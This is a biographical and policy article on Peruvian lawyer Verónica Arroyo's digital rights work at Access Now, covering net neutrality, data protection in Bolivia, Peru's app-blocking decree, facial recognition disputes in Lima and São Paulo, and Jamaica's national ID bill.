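# Verónica Arroyo: her career and work in digital rights

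## From law studies in Lima to policy work across Latin America

Verónica Arroyo is a Peruvian lawyer who worked on digital rights in Latin America at Access Now, an international organisation that runs campaigns, analyses policy and gives technical help to activists. Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy and free expression, as they apply to the internet and digital technology. Arroyo started at Access Now as an intern, became a policy associate and later held more senior posts. These jobs may not be current, as her profile on the organisation's site is titled *Verónica Arroyo (Archived Bio)* and its newest post dates from August 2022.

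Much of her work concerned data protection law, which governs when organisations may collect and use information about people, and what those people can demand of them. Biometric data, which are bodily measurements used to recognise a person, such as those of a face or fingerprint, are particularly delicate because someone whose fingerprint leaks cannot replace it like a password.

Arroyo earned her law degree at the Pontificia Universidad Católica del Perú, in Lima. According to Access Now, she also holds a diploma from the Universidad de San Andrés in Argentina in internet governance, the rules, technical standards and institutions through which governments, companies, engineers and users decide how the internet runs. Before joining Access Now, she worked as a legal assistant in a Peruvian law firm and as a teaching assistant in human rights, antitrust and media law. Her biographies give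 no dates for her studies or these jobs.

### Youth@IGF and the Youth Observatory

Arroyo entered internet policy through Youth@IGF, a training programme created to bring younger people to the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The IGF is an annual United Nations meeting where governments, companies, engineers and campaigners discuss internet policy without taking binding decisions. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, and CGI.br, the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, launched the programme in 2015. The first round combined an online course with scholarships to attend the forum, and was for people aged 18 to 25 from Latin America and the Caribbean, according to CGI.br's *Program launched to encourage youth participation in IGF 2015* (2015). In 2016 the organisers opened it worldwide. They planned to put 200 people through the coursework and send the best to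 that year's forum in Guadalajara, Mexico, according to the Internet Society's *Bringing Youth to the Internet Governance Discussions*.

Arroyo was a fellow in the 2016 round. She later described two months of study and coaching, during which the fellows also carried out the Internet Ambassadors project. This is evidently Embajadores de Internet, the educational project she co-founded, according to RightsCon's *Verónica Arroyo*, a speaker biography from Access Now's own conference. The Internet Society's *Verónica Arroyo*, an undated biography from her time as an intern, lists her as the project's director.

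She was also a member of the Youth Observatory and later its vice chair. Young people from several Latin American and Caribbean countries founded this non-profit in September 2015 to interest their peers in internet governance, and the Internet Society began funding it in 2016. Its project manager, Carlos Guerrero, reported in the Internet Society's *They are young and passionate. They will rule the future Internet* (2017) that it had trained more than 100 people by early 2017, some through its own courses and some at a regional youth meeting in Costa Rica. Its approach to privacy started from what teenagers already worry about. Cavalli (2016), in *Youth aren’t the future. We’re the present*, contrasted warnings about credit cards, which meant little to a young user, with the question of who had seen her pictures on Facebook.

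### The 2016 essay on net neutrality

After the forum Arroyo wrote a short signed essay, *A youth view on the debates of the IGF*, which the telecommunications company Telefónica put on its website without a date. It is fairly certain that the year was 2016, because she mentions a workshop on regulating apps at which the internet pioneer Vint Cerf spoke. The Internet Governance Forum's *Are We All OTTs?* (2016) dates that workshop to 7 December 2016 and places Cerf on the panel. Arroyo also writes of fellows from all over the world, which would not fit the 2015 round.

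The first of the essay's two disputes is about net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Zero-rated offers strain this principle by letting customers use certain apps without touching their data allowance. A messaging service may therefore cost nothing to use while its competitors use up paid data. Some regulators want to examine these offers before they go on sale.

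Arroyo opposed prior approval of that kind. She accepted the aim of an open internet but thought the principle needed adapting to what users want. She argued that in Latin America, government agencies that often know little about internet governance would have to check every data bundle. Providers competing to offer popular apps for free would have to wait for a permit, and consumers would be worse off.

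The usual argument for prior approval starts with the provider's power over its customers. A person with a small prepaid allowance has a strong reason to choose a free app over a better one that uses data, and the provider decides which app is free. If a regulator steps in only after complaints, the favoured app may already have won the market, and a small competitor may go out of business before the regulator acts. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, argues for treating network operators strictly because they often hold a monopoly, or exclusive control of a scarce public resource such as radio spectrum, and could use it to restrict which services customers reach.

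Arroyo's objection does not really answer this argument. She objects that agencies are slow and poorly informed, but the harm to competition can be real even if they are. She also names no offer that a regulator delayed. Her objection is stronger against a rule that requires official approval for every bundle than against one that bans a few clearly described practices in advance. Telefónica also had a stake in the question, since operators would have to ask for permission.

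Her second subject was "over-the-top" services, or OTTs, which are apps offered over the internet by companies that don't own the network. She had ride-hailing and short-term lodging in mind. She wrote that bureaucratic regulation in Peru had pushed much of the transport trade into informality, and that apps connecting passengers with drivers had been a remedy. She therefore doubted that governments should regulate these services again. Public Knowledge likewise rejects the idea that apps and network operators need the same rules, because apps can face more competition. But that argument is about market power, and passengers have other reasons to want rules, such as safety, which she does not discuss in the essay. The essay ends more tentatively than it begins, with the remark that there were many other opinions still to hear.

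### From intern to policy associate

The oldest posts on Arroyo's Access Now profile date from October 2017 and are probably from her internship. The profile lists no posts between December 2017 and September 2018. Her next title, Latin America Policy Associate, first appears in January 2019, in a statement published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site. She was therefore promoted between late 2017 and January 2019, and the return of regular posts in September 2018 suggests it was in the later part of that period.

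Hiperderecho, a Peruvian non-profit founded in 2012 that works on digital rights, comes up often in Arroyo's work. It has cooperated with Access Now, for example on requests for information about facial recognition cameras in Lima in November 2019. Her biographies at Access Now, RightsCon and the Internet Society do not list a post at Hiperderecho. She is also not credited in its *La Voz de la Internet Peruana* (2017), a crowdsourced report on Peruvian internet policy, but this is weak evidence that she never worked there, because the credits cover only one project.

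Arroyo's Access Now profile lists texts she may not have written. Besides articles, it includes several press releases, an advertisement for a contractor's job, and joint letters signed by several organisations, which cannot be credited to one author. A listing connects Arroyo with a text, but only a byline would show that she wrote it. Where a text has no byline, the arguments below are best read as Access Now's position on a subject that was part of her job.

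With that proviso, the list gives a good idea of her field:

- In Chile, a post of October 2017 criticised a new decree on data retention, the compulsory storage of communications records, which critics called the "Spy Decree".
- In Paraguay, Access Now welcomed the veto of a biometrics bill that same month and called for a comprehensive data protection law.
- In Panama, it joined other groups in October 2018 in asking legislators to suspend the vote on a rushed data protection bill until civil society had taken part in the debate.
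- In Brazil, it responded to reports that campaigners had misused personal data to manipulate voters over WhatsApp before the 2018 presidential election.
- In Honduras, it complained in March 2019 that the country's first internet governance forum had left two urgent subjects, personal data and free expression, off the programme.

### Venezuela's cyberspace bill

On 14 January 2019, news leaked of Venezuela's draft Constitutional Law of Cyberspace. Nicolás Maduro's government was about to present it to the Constituent National Assembly, a legislative body of disputed legitimacy that the government had organised in 2017. Two days earlier, the monitoring group NetBlocks had reported that the state internet provider, CANTV, was blocking Wikipedia.

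The draft declared Venezuelan sovereignty over cyberspace and proposed a single authority to control it. The president would appoint and dismiss its directors freely (Article 37). The authority could monitor and record data passing through any internet or telecommunications service (Article 25), and users and companies would have to open any "technological resource" to it on request (Article 24). The state could process sensitive data without consent (Article 22). Messaging services would have to remove broad categories of content without a prior court order (Article 26). Article 4 widened the definition of terrorism to include online activity that might cause "economic, political, or social destabilization".

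Access Now's *A bill in Venezuela seeks to give the government absolute control*, which Arroyo's profile lists, objects mainly that the bill enabled censorship without a court or due process. Access Now then drafted a joint letter with the organisation Derechos Digitales and Venezuelan activists, and dozens of groups signed it, including Hiperderecho. Access Now's *Against the Constitutional Law of Cyberspace bill* (2019) also objects that the draft obliged users to respect the integrity of personal data, when the state should guarantee that protection to them.

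The wording mattered because Article 26's list of content to suppress included not only child pornography and sexual exploitation but also the "destabilization of the Nation", which could cover criticism of economic policy. A company threatened with sanctions has little reason to distinguish such criticism from real destabilization. The Constituent Assembly's 2017 law against hate, which carried prison terms of up to 20 years, made a generous reading even harder. According to the signatories, the authorities were using that law to persecute political opponents.

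In a statement carried by Scoop, Arroyo said that the government held on to power through misinformation and tight control of communications, and called the attack on free expression "emblematic of the attack on democracy itself".

Other organisations raised similar objections. On 22 January 2019, the Inter American Press Association argued in *IAPA concerned at legislation in Venezuela* that state blocking and filtering amounted to prior restraint under the American Convention on Human Rights. The joint letter had warned that the assembly could approve the bill that same month. It is unclear what happened to the bill afterwards.

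The Venezuelan case is also part of a wider campaign by #KeepItOn, a coalition against internet shutdowns. The coalition counts the blocking of an entire major platform as a shutdown, even if the rest of the internet stays up. By that definition, CANTV's blocking of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, in June 2018 was a shutdown. Arroyo's profile includes a February 2020 announcement of the coalition's findings for 2019. According to Access Now's summary, the coalition recorded more shutdowns that year, some longer than before and some aimed more narrowly at vulnerable communities.

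### A data protection guide for Bolivia

Bolivia had no general data protection law, and the *Guía básica sobre datos personales para Bolivia* (2019) aimed to start a debate about one. Access Now wrote the guide with the Bolivian foundation InternetBolivia.org and announced it on 3 April 2019. The guide has no named author, but it lists Arroyo, a policy associate, as Access Now's contact.

The guide is for ordinary readers and uses familiar annoyances, such as a sales call from an unknown company, to show why they should care about their data. It also gives a topical example from Bolivia, where people had discovered before the primary elections that they were listed as members of parties they had never joined. Another example comes from Peru, Arroyo's own country, where from 2015 to 2018 anyone could download people's photographs, addresses and voting groups from the national identity registry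 without setting off an alarm.

The guide's definition of personal data includes anything that makes a person identifiable after further analysis, so camera footage and GPS positions count as well as names and addresses. Whoever decides why and how to use the data is responsible for it. In Bolivia, the identity service SEGIP is responsible for the identity card database. A supermarket that hires a firm to study its customers' purchases remains responsible, though the firm must also obey the law. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, move it to another provider, or demand an explanation of an automated decision. The "right to be forgotten" lets people have old information removed from search results. The guide calls this right controversial because the public may lose access to facts that matter.

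Its legal argument is that Bolivia had scattered data protection provisions but no general law. Article 21.2 of the constitution protects privacy, honour and image. Article 130 lets people go to court if someone prevents them from seeing, correcting or objecting to data held about them. The telecommunications law had a provision on users' privacy, and Article 12 of the recent digital citizenship law limited the use of data to the purpose set by law. Access Now concluded that legislators clearly saw the need for data protection, but that each text took its own approach, sometimes conflicting with the others, and left out some of the rights and principles. It recommended a general law and an independent authority to enforce it, citing Chile and Brazil, where the lack of such an authority had left legislation unenforced.

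Within the year, in 2019, InternetBolivia.org presented a draft law to the Legislative Assembly. IAPP's *Presentan anteproyecto de protección de datos* gives the date as 10 May. The guide's examples of sensitive data include health, genetics, religion and income, but not biometrics. The foundation's text, the *Anteproyecto ley de protección de datos personales*, is more exact on this point, adding biometric data that uniquely identify a person. The proposal did not become law, and Bolivia still had no general data protection statute in 2024. Ecuador, which the guide had also listed as lacking one, passed its own in 2021.

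### Peru's decree against transport apps

In the last of these cases, Arroyo returned to the subject of her 2016 essay. Motorcycle taxis are illegal in Peru but common in Lima, where Picap, a Colombian app for hailing them, began operating in September 2019. On 13 November the newspaper *El Comercio* published chat logs in which Picap drivers shared the personal data of passengers, mostly women, and organised armed attacks.

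The government reacted within a day with Decree 035-2019-MTC, of 14 November, which empowered the Ministry of Transport and Communications to order internet providers to block apps and websites used to offer illegal transport. Providers that refused could be fined up to about $445,000. According to Morachimo's *Digging Deep into Silent Internet Censorship in Peru*, the ministry itself identified the services, drew up the list and issued the orders. On 15 November it told the country's four internet providers to block motorcycle taxi apps, and they partly complied. The ministry also asked Google and Apple to remove the apps from their stores, but Picap was still available there a month later.

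Arroyo's profile lists Access Now's *Blocking apps by ministerial decree enables illegal content takedowns in Peru*, from December 2019. The paper condemns the violence but criticizes the decree as a response to it. Its main legal objection is that the decree bypassed the courts. Under the Inter-American human rights system, which binds Peru, a restriction on expression has to be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and an independent court should decide whether it is. Peru's net neutrality rules also barred providers from blocking an app without a court order, except in emergencies or when the telecommunications regulator accepted the measure as non-arbitrary. The ministry relied on Article 13 of the net neutrality regulation, which lets providers block services where a specific law requires it. Access Now replied that the ministry had read this article in isolation, and that other Peruvian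 law and the Inter-American rules limited what such a "specific law" could be.

Access Now also raised practical objections. The order against Picap affected Amazon Web Services and Heroku, which host many unrelated services. The ministry had identified 18 companies, all of which advertised on Facebook, so a literal reading of the decree could have justified blocking Facebook too. Access Now also argued that the ministry had other ways of pursuing Picap directly. This last point matters a good deal to the argument because proportionality depends on whether a milder measure would have worked, but Access Now did not say what those other measures were or how quickly they could have protected passengers.

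On 11 December Hiperderecho brought an *acción popular*, a court action against decrees that breach the constitution. It also filed complaints against the four providers with the telecommunications regulator to obtain a ruling on Article 13. The outcome of the court action is unclear, but the ministry's power to have such sites blocked seems to have survived the first challenge, since Guerrero describes it as still in force in *Error 404*, a later, undated article.

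The 2019 post shares the 2016 essay's distrust of officials who decide in advance which apps people may use, and its view that Lima's informal transport is the underlying problem. But in 2016 Arroyo treated net neutrality as a good principle that could turn into red tape and keep free apps from consumers, while in 2019 Access Now relied on it to keep an app from being blocked. The two positions are compatible, since one can tolerate a provider favouring an app and still object to a ministry banning one. The post based its defence of users on courts and human rights standards, and made little of the essay's earlier appeal to innovation and consumer choice. It also relied partly on a telecommunications regulator, the kind of agency whose competence Arroyo had doubted three years before.

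## Work on facial recognition and public surveillance, 2019 to 2022

On 14 November 2019, Access Now published a post about three districts of Lima that had begun to install facial recognition cameras without consulting residents or telling them much about the plans. Access Now regarded this as mass surveillance and, together with Hiperderecho, filed requests for information. Public surveillance remained one of Arroyo's main subjects until 2022. Her profile still lists texts she may not have written, but from 2021 there are also statements in her name and a report that credits her as an author.

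### How the cameras work

A live facial recognition system searches a crowd for people on a watch list, such as those with outstanding arrest warrants. The software finds each face in the video and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features. It then scores how similar this template is to that of each person on the list. If a score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen, the police receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person. When someone unlocks a phone with their face, by contrast, the software compares one face with one stored template.

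A low threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more strangers who resemble them. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms, because hardly anyone in a crowd is wanted. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 people walk through a station in a day, and 10 of them are on the watch list. The system recognises 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. The police get 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so more than 90% of the alerts are false.

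Reliable figures on the accuracy of surveillance systems are hard to get. In *Tecnologia de vigilância na América Latina*, the Portuguese edition of a report on surveillance suppliers, Pisanu, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) asked Brazilian authorities how accurate their systems were. Officials in the state of Bahia replied that theirs alerts the police at a probability of 90%, and the city of Campina Grande claimed an accuracy above 85%. Neither gave the number of false alerts, so it is hard to tell from these percentages how many innocent people the police stop.

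Software that guesses emotion or gender sorts each face into categories, such as "happy" or "woman", without needing a watch list or having to identify the person. It may label a neutral expression as anger or assign a transgender passenger the wrong gender, but it does not mistake a passenger for a particular fugitive.

### La Victoria

On 16 October 2020 Access Now published a statement calling on La Victoria, a district of Lima, to protect people's biometric data. Peru's data protection authority received a complaint against the municipality the same day. Power Law Africa's *Peru* (2022) attributes the complaint to Access Now and Hiperderecho and dates it to 2019. The official record, *Resolución Directoral N.º 103-2024-JUS/DGTAIPD* (Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos, 2024), dates it to October 2020 and refers to a single complainant, whose name the ministry removed. This person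 may have acted for the two organisations.

Inspectors examined the system remotely in April 2021. They concluded that La Victoria was not processing personal data through facial recognition cameras, but that it lacked proper procedures for controlling its operators' access. The municipality later documented who could log in, but not what each operator could do in the system or how often it reviewed those permissions. In July 2022 the authority fined the municipality 1.84 tax units, the unit Peru uses to set fines, for a minor breach of the security rules. The authority rejected the municipality's appeal in December 2024, more than four years after the complaint.

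Access Now announced the fine as a victory over the illegitimate use of personal data, in a release that Arroyo's profile does not list. The victory was modest, since the fine was for missing procedures and not for recognising faces. But the district may have used facial recognition. The Ministerio de Justicia y Derechos Humanos identifies the district's surveillance software as AnyVision 1.24.0, and AnyVision is an Israeli company that specialises in facial recognition. The municipality may have left that function off, or stopped using it before the inspectors looked.

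### Three disputes over the São Paulo metro

The São Paulo cases are easy to confuse because they involve two operators. The Companhia do Metropolitano, or Metro, is the main metro company, and ViaQuatro runs Line 4 under a concession.

In the first dispute, six Brazilian organisations sought information about a monitoring system with facial recognition that Metro was planning, and a judge granted their request in February 2020. Access Now publicised the order but was evidently not one of the six. Pisanu and colleagues later identified the supplier as Johnson Controls, a company based in Ireland, which Metro had chosen through an international tender.

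Access Now took part in the second dispute, over emotion and gender detection. In April 2018 ViaQuatro introduced advertising panels with cameras that tried to recognise the emotion, gender and age of passengers looking at the adverts. Idec, a Brazilian consumer institute, sued the company that August, according to Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court*. A court provisionally ordered ViaQuatro to stop collecting data, and the company covered the cameras with stickers.

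According to the judgment published by Idec, ViaQuatro argued that the panels did not perform facial recognition because they detected faces and expressions without linking the images to identified people. Access Now filed an expert opinion on 23 June 2020. Access Now's *Data for sale in Brazil* (2020) summarises the opinion's main points: emotion detection has no sound scientific basis, and automated gender recognition systematically harms trans and non-binary people. Access Now also argued that the system processed data that could identify passengers. This last argument answers the defence most directly, because a company can collect images that would let it identify people even if it never looks up their names.

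On 7 May 2021 Judge Patrícia Martins ordered ViaQuatro not to capture images, sound or other personal data of passengers without their prior consent. Access Now covered the ruling in *Privacy win for 350,000 people in São Paulo*. The order was narrower than Access Now's headline that the court had blocked facial recognition cameras in the metro, since it bound one operator and allowed filming with consent. Arroyo welcomed the ruling as a precedent that such technology, "especially automated gender and emotion recognition", involves processing biometric data. She called on governments to ban automated gender recognition in public spaces. ViaQuatro appealed and lost on 10 May 2023, and the court raised the fine fivefold to R$500,000, according to Idec (2023).

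The third dispute was about Metro's own system. Biometric Update's *Brazilian subway operator pushing facial recognition despite sustained protests* reports that the media-rights group Intervozes and several other organisations sued on 3 March 2022, after studying what Metro had disclosed under the court order that followed the 2020 request. The plaintiffs objected that the system had cost more than R$50 million, worked without consent, was biased against people who were not white men, and put children at particular risk.

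On 23 March a São Paulo court ordered Metro to stop using the technology, and in mid-April it rejected the company's appeal. Metro had argued that its monitoring complied with Brazil's data protection law, according to Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022). Biometric Update's *Court orders suspension of facial recognition use in Sao Paulo metro* reports that the court also barred Metro from installing new equipment, but it names ViaQuatro as the system's operator, apparently mixing up the two cases. Access Now does not appear to have taken part in this suit.

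### The pandemic, new laws and Costa Rica

In May 2020 Access Now published a post on surveillance technologies for controlling COVID-19 in Latin America. According to Pisanu and colleagues, Argentina tested thermal cameras at a Buenos Aires railway terminal and used others on buses and at Ezeiza airport to find travellers with a fever. Argentine provinces used phone apps to enforce quarantine. In Ecuador, the Inter-American Development Bank helped the government develop software that measured the distance between people on footage from existing street cameras. None of these uses requires facial recognition. The worry was that the equipment would outlast the emergency and that officials would find other uses for it.

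In December 2020 Access Now turned its attention to Buenos Aires, Brasília and Uruguay, where governments wanted legal authority to use facial recognition in the name of public security. Buenos Aires had been using the technology since 2019, and in October 2020 its legislature amended Law 5688 to allow facial recognition for finding fugitives on a national list. The next month Brasília passed Law 6.712, which requires a person to review each identification before anyone acts on it. Pisanu and colleagues considered this good practice, but they criticised the law for requiring no cybersecurity measures and giving people no procedure for exercising their rights. As of August 2021 they knew of no use of the technology for public security in Brasília.

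In January 2021, Access Now published an article on Costa Rica that dealt with biometric data more generally. The previous year had begun there with a scandal over a presidential data analysis unit's access to confidential data, and ended with 195 facial recognition cameras in Alajuela and a bill that would have allowed trade in biometric data. Four days after the article, Access Now reported on a proposal for a modern data protection law in Costa Rica.

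### The 2021 report on suppliers

*Surveillance Tech in Latin America: Made Abroad, Deployed at Home* appeared on 9 August 2021 and is Arroyo's most substantial credited work on the subject. It names her and her colleague Gaspar Pisanu as Access Now's two authors. The others came from the Asociación por los Derechos Civiles (ADC) in Argentina, the Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet (LAPIN) in Brazil, and LaLibre.net in Ecuador, and each of these partner organisations wrote the chapter on its own country. The chapters on the companies have no separate byline, so Arroyo's share of them is unknown.

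The groups did most of the research in the last quarter of 2020. They searched procurement records, official announcements and news stories, interviewed company representatives, and sent freedom of information requests. They then compared the suppliers' business methods and human rights records across the three countries. The main companies were AnyVision, Hikvision, Dahua, Cellebrite, Huawei, ZTE, NEC, IDEMIA and Verint.

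Much of what they learned was about secrecy. LAPIN sent 33 requests in Brazil, and most of the replies were vague. In Argentina, the province of Córdoba did not answer either of two requests. Mendoza named its suppliers but withheld the specifications, citing public security. ECU911, Ecuador's emergency and camera service, invoked state secrecy and denied having cameras capable of facial recognition, although several official announcements indicated that it had them.

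Pisanu and colleagues nevertheless reconstructed a good deal:

- In Argentina, the airport police bought AnyVision licences directly from a reseller in December 2017, for about $48,000. The system could compare faces with a register of 2.5 million. A national biometric database, SIBIOS, had grown since 2011 into a resource that many public bodies could search without a warrant.
- In Brazil, companies gave equipment to local governments for trials on the public. Dahua supplied the city of Mogi das Cruzes free of charge for a religious festival, and the police built a database of wanted and missing people with pictures taken from social media profiles.
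- In Ecuador, ECU911 controlled more than 6,600 cameras, some with facial recognition. President Lenín Moreno said in 2019 that the service had been a tool for spying on political opponents.

The Ecuadorian case is probably the most damaging because the admission came from the head of state, though he was describing the service's past and had a political interest in doing so. The evidence on whether the cameras reduce crime is weaker. The authorities did not publish the information outsiders needed to judge this, so the groups could show that officials had failed to prove a benefit, but not that the cameras had none.

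At the launch, Arroyo said that a region which "embraces techno-solutionism", the belief that technology can fix social problems, had become an ideal client for foreign suppliers. Access Now's *Made abroad, deployed at home* also repeats the finding that companies were testing "free" systems on people without their knowledge.

None of the companies accepted the offer to comment before publication. Access Now tried again in 2022 with the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, and nine of the 23 replied. Access Now's *Remote biometric surveillance in Latin America* (2023) compares their answers with the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. Several companies said that customers alone were responsible for how they used the products. This falls short of the principles, which require suppliers to try to prevent harms linked to what they sell. IDEMIA denied having any surveillance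 technology in the three countries and described its systems as forensic identification. That disagreement is partly about definitions, since searching recorded footage after a crime differs from scanning a crowd live, though both can identify people who never agreed to it. The follow-up does not name Arroyo.

### The case for a ban and the replies to it

In June 2021 Access Now and more than 175 organisations, activists and researchers published a letter calling for a worldwide ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric tools that enable mass or discriminatory surveillance. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, European Digital Rights, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and Idec helped to prepare the letter. It asked governments to stop funding these tools and to prohibit public and private bodies from using them for such surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. The proposed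 ban did not cover using facial recognition to unlock a phone.

Arroyo argued in the announcement that governments justify the technology by citing public security and promising legal safeguards. She told Access Now that experience in the region showed that these "safeguards are only a facade to mask the harms". In April 2022 Access Now repeated the demand in an article on her profile, asking what the rest of Latin America was waiting for now that Buenos Aires and São Paulo had suspended facial recognition.

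Much in the 2021 report supports her. Brazil's data protection law does not apply to public security, which is what the police use these cameras for. Argentina's law has exceptions that governments relied on for surveillance programmes. In November 2020, a joint letter on Arroyo's profile had also objected to nominating members of the armed forces as directors of Brazil's data protection authority, which was supposed to be independent.

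The errors also affect some groups more than others. A 2019 test by the US standards institute NIST found that AnyVision's algorithm, like many others, performed worse on African and East Asian faces than on Eastern European ones. A Brazilian study examined 151 cases in which police had used facial recognition. The person's race was recorded in 42 of them, and 38 of those people were black. That sample is small and does not separate the effect of software errors from that of police decisions about where to put cameras and whom to list. Whatever the cause, mistaken identifications have put people in custody. In Rio de Janeiro in 2019, police held a man for several days before discovering their mistake. In Buenos Aires, they held Guillermo Ibarrola for six days over a crime he had not committed, according to Derechos Digitales.

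City governments present facial recognition as a way to fight crime. *Regulating facial recognition in Latin America* (Caeiro, 2022), a study published by the British policy institute Chatham House, reports that when Buenos Aires introduced live facial recognition in 2019, its deputy mayor said the police could now work more efficiently, and Argentina's transport minister said train passengers would feel even safer. Crime worries many people in the region. Brazil had 57,956 homicides in 2018, and in an Argentine survey nine in ten people thought it fairly or very likely that they would soon be victims of a crime. The study calls the public safety argument compelling and notes that the public seems to accept it.

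Officials can also point to arrests in Bahia, where police made more than 200 with the help of facial recognition between December 2018 and August 2020. During the 2020 carnival in Salvador, the state capital, cameras recorded 4.3 million faces and police detained 42 people. Defenders could argue that police might otherwise have missed those 42, and that scanning does little harm to everyone else if the system deletes their data at once. But operators need not delete anything, and the International Bar Association's *Navigating the complexities of facial recognition for public security in Latin America* notes that such systems can keep almost everything the cameras record as long as there is storage. The arrest figures also leave out wrongful stops and do not show whether crime fell.

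Caeiro's Chatham House study takes a position between the two. Caeiro concedes that the arguments for a ban are compelling, but argues that having no safeguards would be worse than having some. The study proposes strict internal and external oversight, compensation or other redress for people the system misidentifies or discriminates against, and open data on how well it performs. Arroyo would presumably answer that governments have promised such things before. Courts in São Paulo did enforce existing law against two metro operators, which partly answers her objection. The La Victoria case better supports her view, because the authority there took nearly two years to impose a small fine and more than two further years to dismiss an appeal.

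A ban would be simpler to apply than a set of conditions, because nobody would have to decide whether a particular watch list was proportionate. But the same institutions would have to enforce it, and the La Victoria inspectors needed months to establish whether a district was using facial recognition at all. A ban would still require disclosure rules and inspectors with access to the software, which are among the safeguards Caeiro wants.

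### Buenos Aires, São Paulo and Lima since the suspensions

These systems continued to spread after the suspensions. In May 2023 the São Paulo Court of Justice let the city resume its tender for Smart Sampa, a network of 20,000 cameras with facial recognition. A lower court had halted the tender over data protection and racial bias, but the official in charge of the appeal found no substantiated evidence that the cameras would worsen discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *São Paulo to proceed with citywide facial recognition program*. It is unclear how many of the cameras were matching faces in 2025 and 2026, or whether the 2022 order against Metro still applies.

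Buenos Aires has continued to buy surveillance equipment. Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026) documents the city's purchases, including its technical requirements for new video cameras in 2024 and 2025. It is uncertain whether live matching has resumed, since the city could use new cameras without switching the recognition software back on.

Lima is moving towards more facial recognition. Hiperderecho (2023) complained to the data protection authority about the metropolitan municipality's cameras, which it said matched faces live against a database. More recently, the interior minister said that 239 cameras fed the National Police command centre and that the goal was more than 3,000. According to *Peru Ramps Up AI Surveillance With New C4 Links, Barranco Cameras*, an undated Particle.news summary, the centre looks for wanted suspects by comparing faces with photographs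 from the national identity registry. The district of Barranco has added its own 115-camera network, which recognises faces and number plates.

If the police can search the whole registry, they are comparing faces with the photographs of ordinary citizens rather than a short list of fugitives. Outsiders would have trouble checking the limits on such searches. Rights and Security International (2025) found that Peruvian authorities regularly refuse requests for information on surveillance, citing national security or operational confidentiality. Access Now and Hiperderecho had sent their first questions about the cameras in Lima six years earlier.

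## Digital identity, public speaking and her career since 2022

On 20 September 2021, IAPP's *Jamaica’s National Identification System proposal raises privacy concerns* quoted Arroyo, still a policy associate, on Jamaica's planned identity scheme. Her archived profile gives two later titles, Policy Analyst for Latin America and Digital ID Policy Lead. She probably received them between that September and August 2022, when the newest post on the profile was published. In July 2020, Scoop had identified her colleague Naman Aggarwal as Access Now's Global Digital Identity Lead, but it is unclear whether she took over his duties.

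Arroyo worked on digital identity before she had the title. Access Now quoted her in its statements on Jamaica and on vaccine certificates in the spring of 2021, a few months before the report on surveillance suppliers appeared.

### How a national digital identity system works

Officials first enrol people by recording their details, checking them against documents such as a birth certificate, photographing their faces and often scanning their fingerprints. Software then compares the new fingerprints with all those on file so that nobody can register twice, a step called deduplication. If it finds no match, the system creates a record and issues a number and usually a card. Jamaica's plan was to store the records centrally and give every citizen a nine-digit number, according to Biometric Update's *Data privacy concerns persist over national digital identity system for Jamaica*.

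A bank or clinic can later use the system to verify someone's identity by checking whether a name and date of birth match the record, or by comparing a new fingerprint with the stored one. The system may log each check, and over the years the log can show where a person banks, travels and sees a doctor.

People can be excluded at each stage. Someone without a birth certificate may be unable to enrol, and a labourer's worn fingerprints may not scan. If a fingerprint check rejects even 1% of genuine users, a welfare programme that pays 300,000 people a month will turn away 3,000 of them each month unless staff can identify them another way.

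Central storage means that one breach can expose the whole population. Jamaica had a warning of this in February 2021, when news broke that its COVID-19 travel system had left immigration records and test results exposed. In the NIDS Coalition's *Submission to the Joint Select Committee of Parliament* (2021), thirteen organisations put the number of people affected at more than 1.1 million. They also argued that every service that asks for a fingerprint gives thieves another chance to copy it. This argument is stronger against everyday fingerprint checks than against using fingerprints once, at enrolment, to prevent double registration. But the coalition added that a basic identity card needs no mass collection of biometric data.

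### Jamaica's National Identification System

Prime Minister Andrew Holness tabled the first bill for the National Identification System (NIDS) on 21 March 2017, according to JIS's *National Identification and Registration Authority Bill Tabled* (2017). Parliament passed it, but the Supreme Court struck it down on 12 April 2019. The court found, among other things, that the law's safeguards were insufficient, according to a statement by church groups in Old Harbour News' *Holness’ push to expedite revised NIDS law causing ‘grave disquiet’* (2020). The government tabled a revised bill in December 2020, and a parliamentary committee received more than 102 written submissions on it, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Reforming digital identification in Jamaica’s low-trust environment*.

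In its 2016 policy, the government justified the system by describing legal identity as a human right and saying that many Jamaicans lacked basic documents. The revised bill was also meant to prevent identity theft and other fraud. Biometric Update's *Jamaica, Pakistan look to ease cash assistance programs with digital ID* reports that Holness later argued NIDS would give people easier access to cash assistance. In 2024 he linked it to productivity gains from digital public services, according to the OPM's *Government Accelerates Digital Transformation with Focus on NIDS Efficiency* (2024), a release from his own office.

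Access Now joined the coalition, led by Jamaicans for Justice and the SlashRoots Foundation, that wrote the February 2021 submission. In a statement to Access Now on 16 March, Arroyo said that Jamaica's existing identity documents excluded some citizens, especially those in vulnerable groups. She called the idea of a new bill laudable, but saw a "real risk that a new system could create more problems than it solves".

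The main disputes were about these provisions:

- The bill let the new authority require 21 items of information, including fingerprints, occupation and a spouse's name, and turn away applicants who withheld some of them. The government's own 2020 policy had promised only four. The coalition wanted to make everything optional that was not needed to establish legal identity.
- The authority could disclose information to third parties on loosely defined grounds. The coalition asked for narrower grounds and for notice to the person beforehand.
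- Logs would show when and where people had used their identity. The coalition wanted people to have control over their own logs.
- The authority would be a government agency under a ministry. The coalition preferred a commission of Parliament or another independent body.

The committee accepted little of this. Access Now's *Jamaica's NIDS bill*, a release of 30 July 2021, criticized the committee for defending the collection of extra data and for rejecting tighter limits on third parties without giving a reason. The committee had also left "accredited third parties" undefined, although they might one day see the logs. Arroyo said that Access Now was disappointed and asked Parliament to take up the recommendations itself. The release credited the committee with wanting a working data protection law in place before NIDS began.

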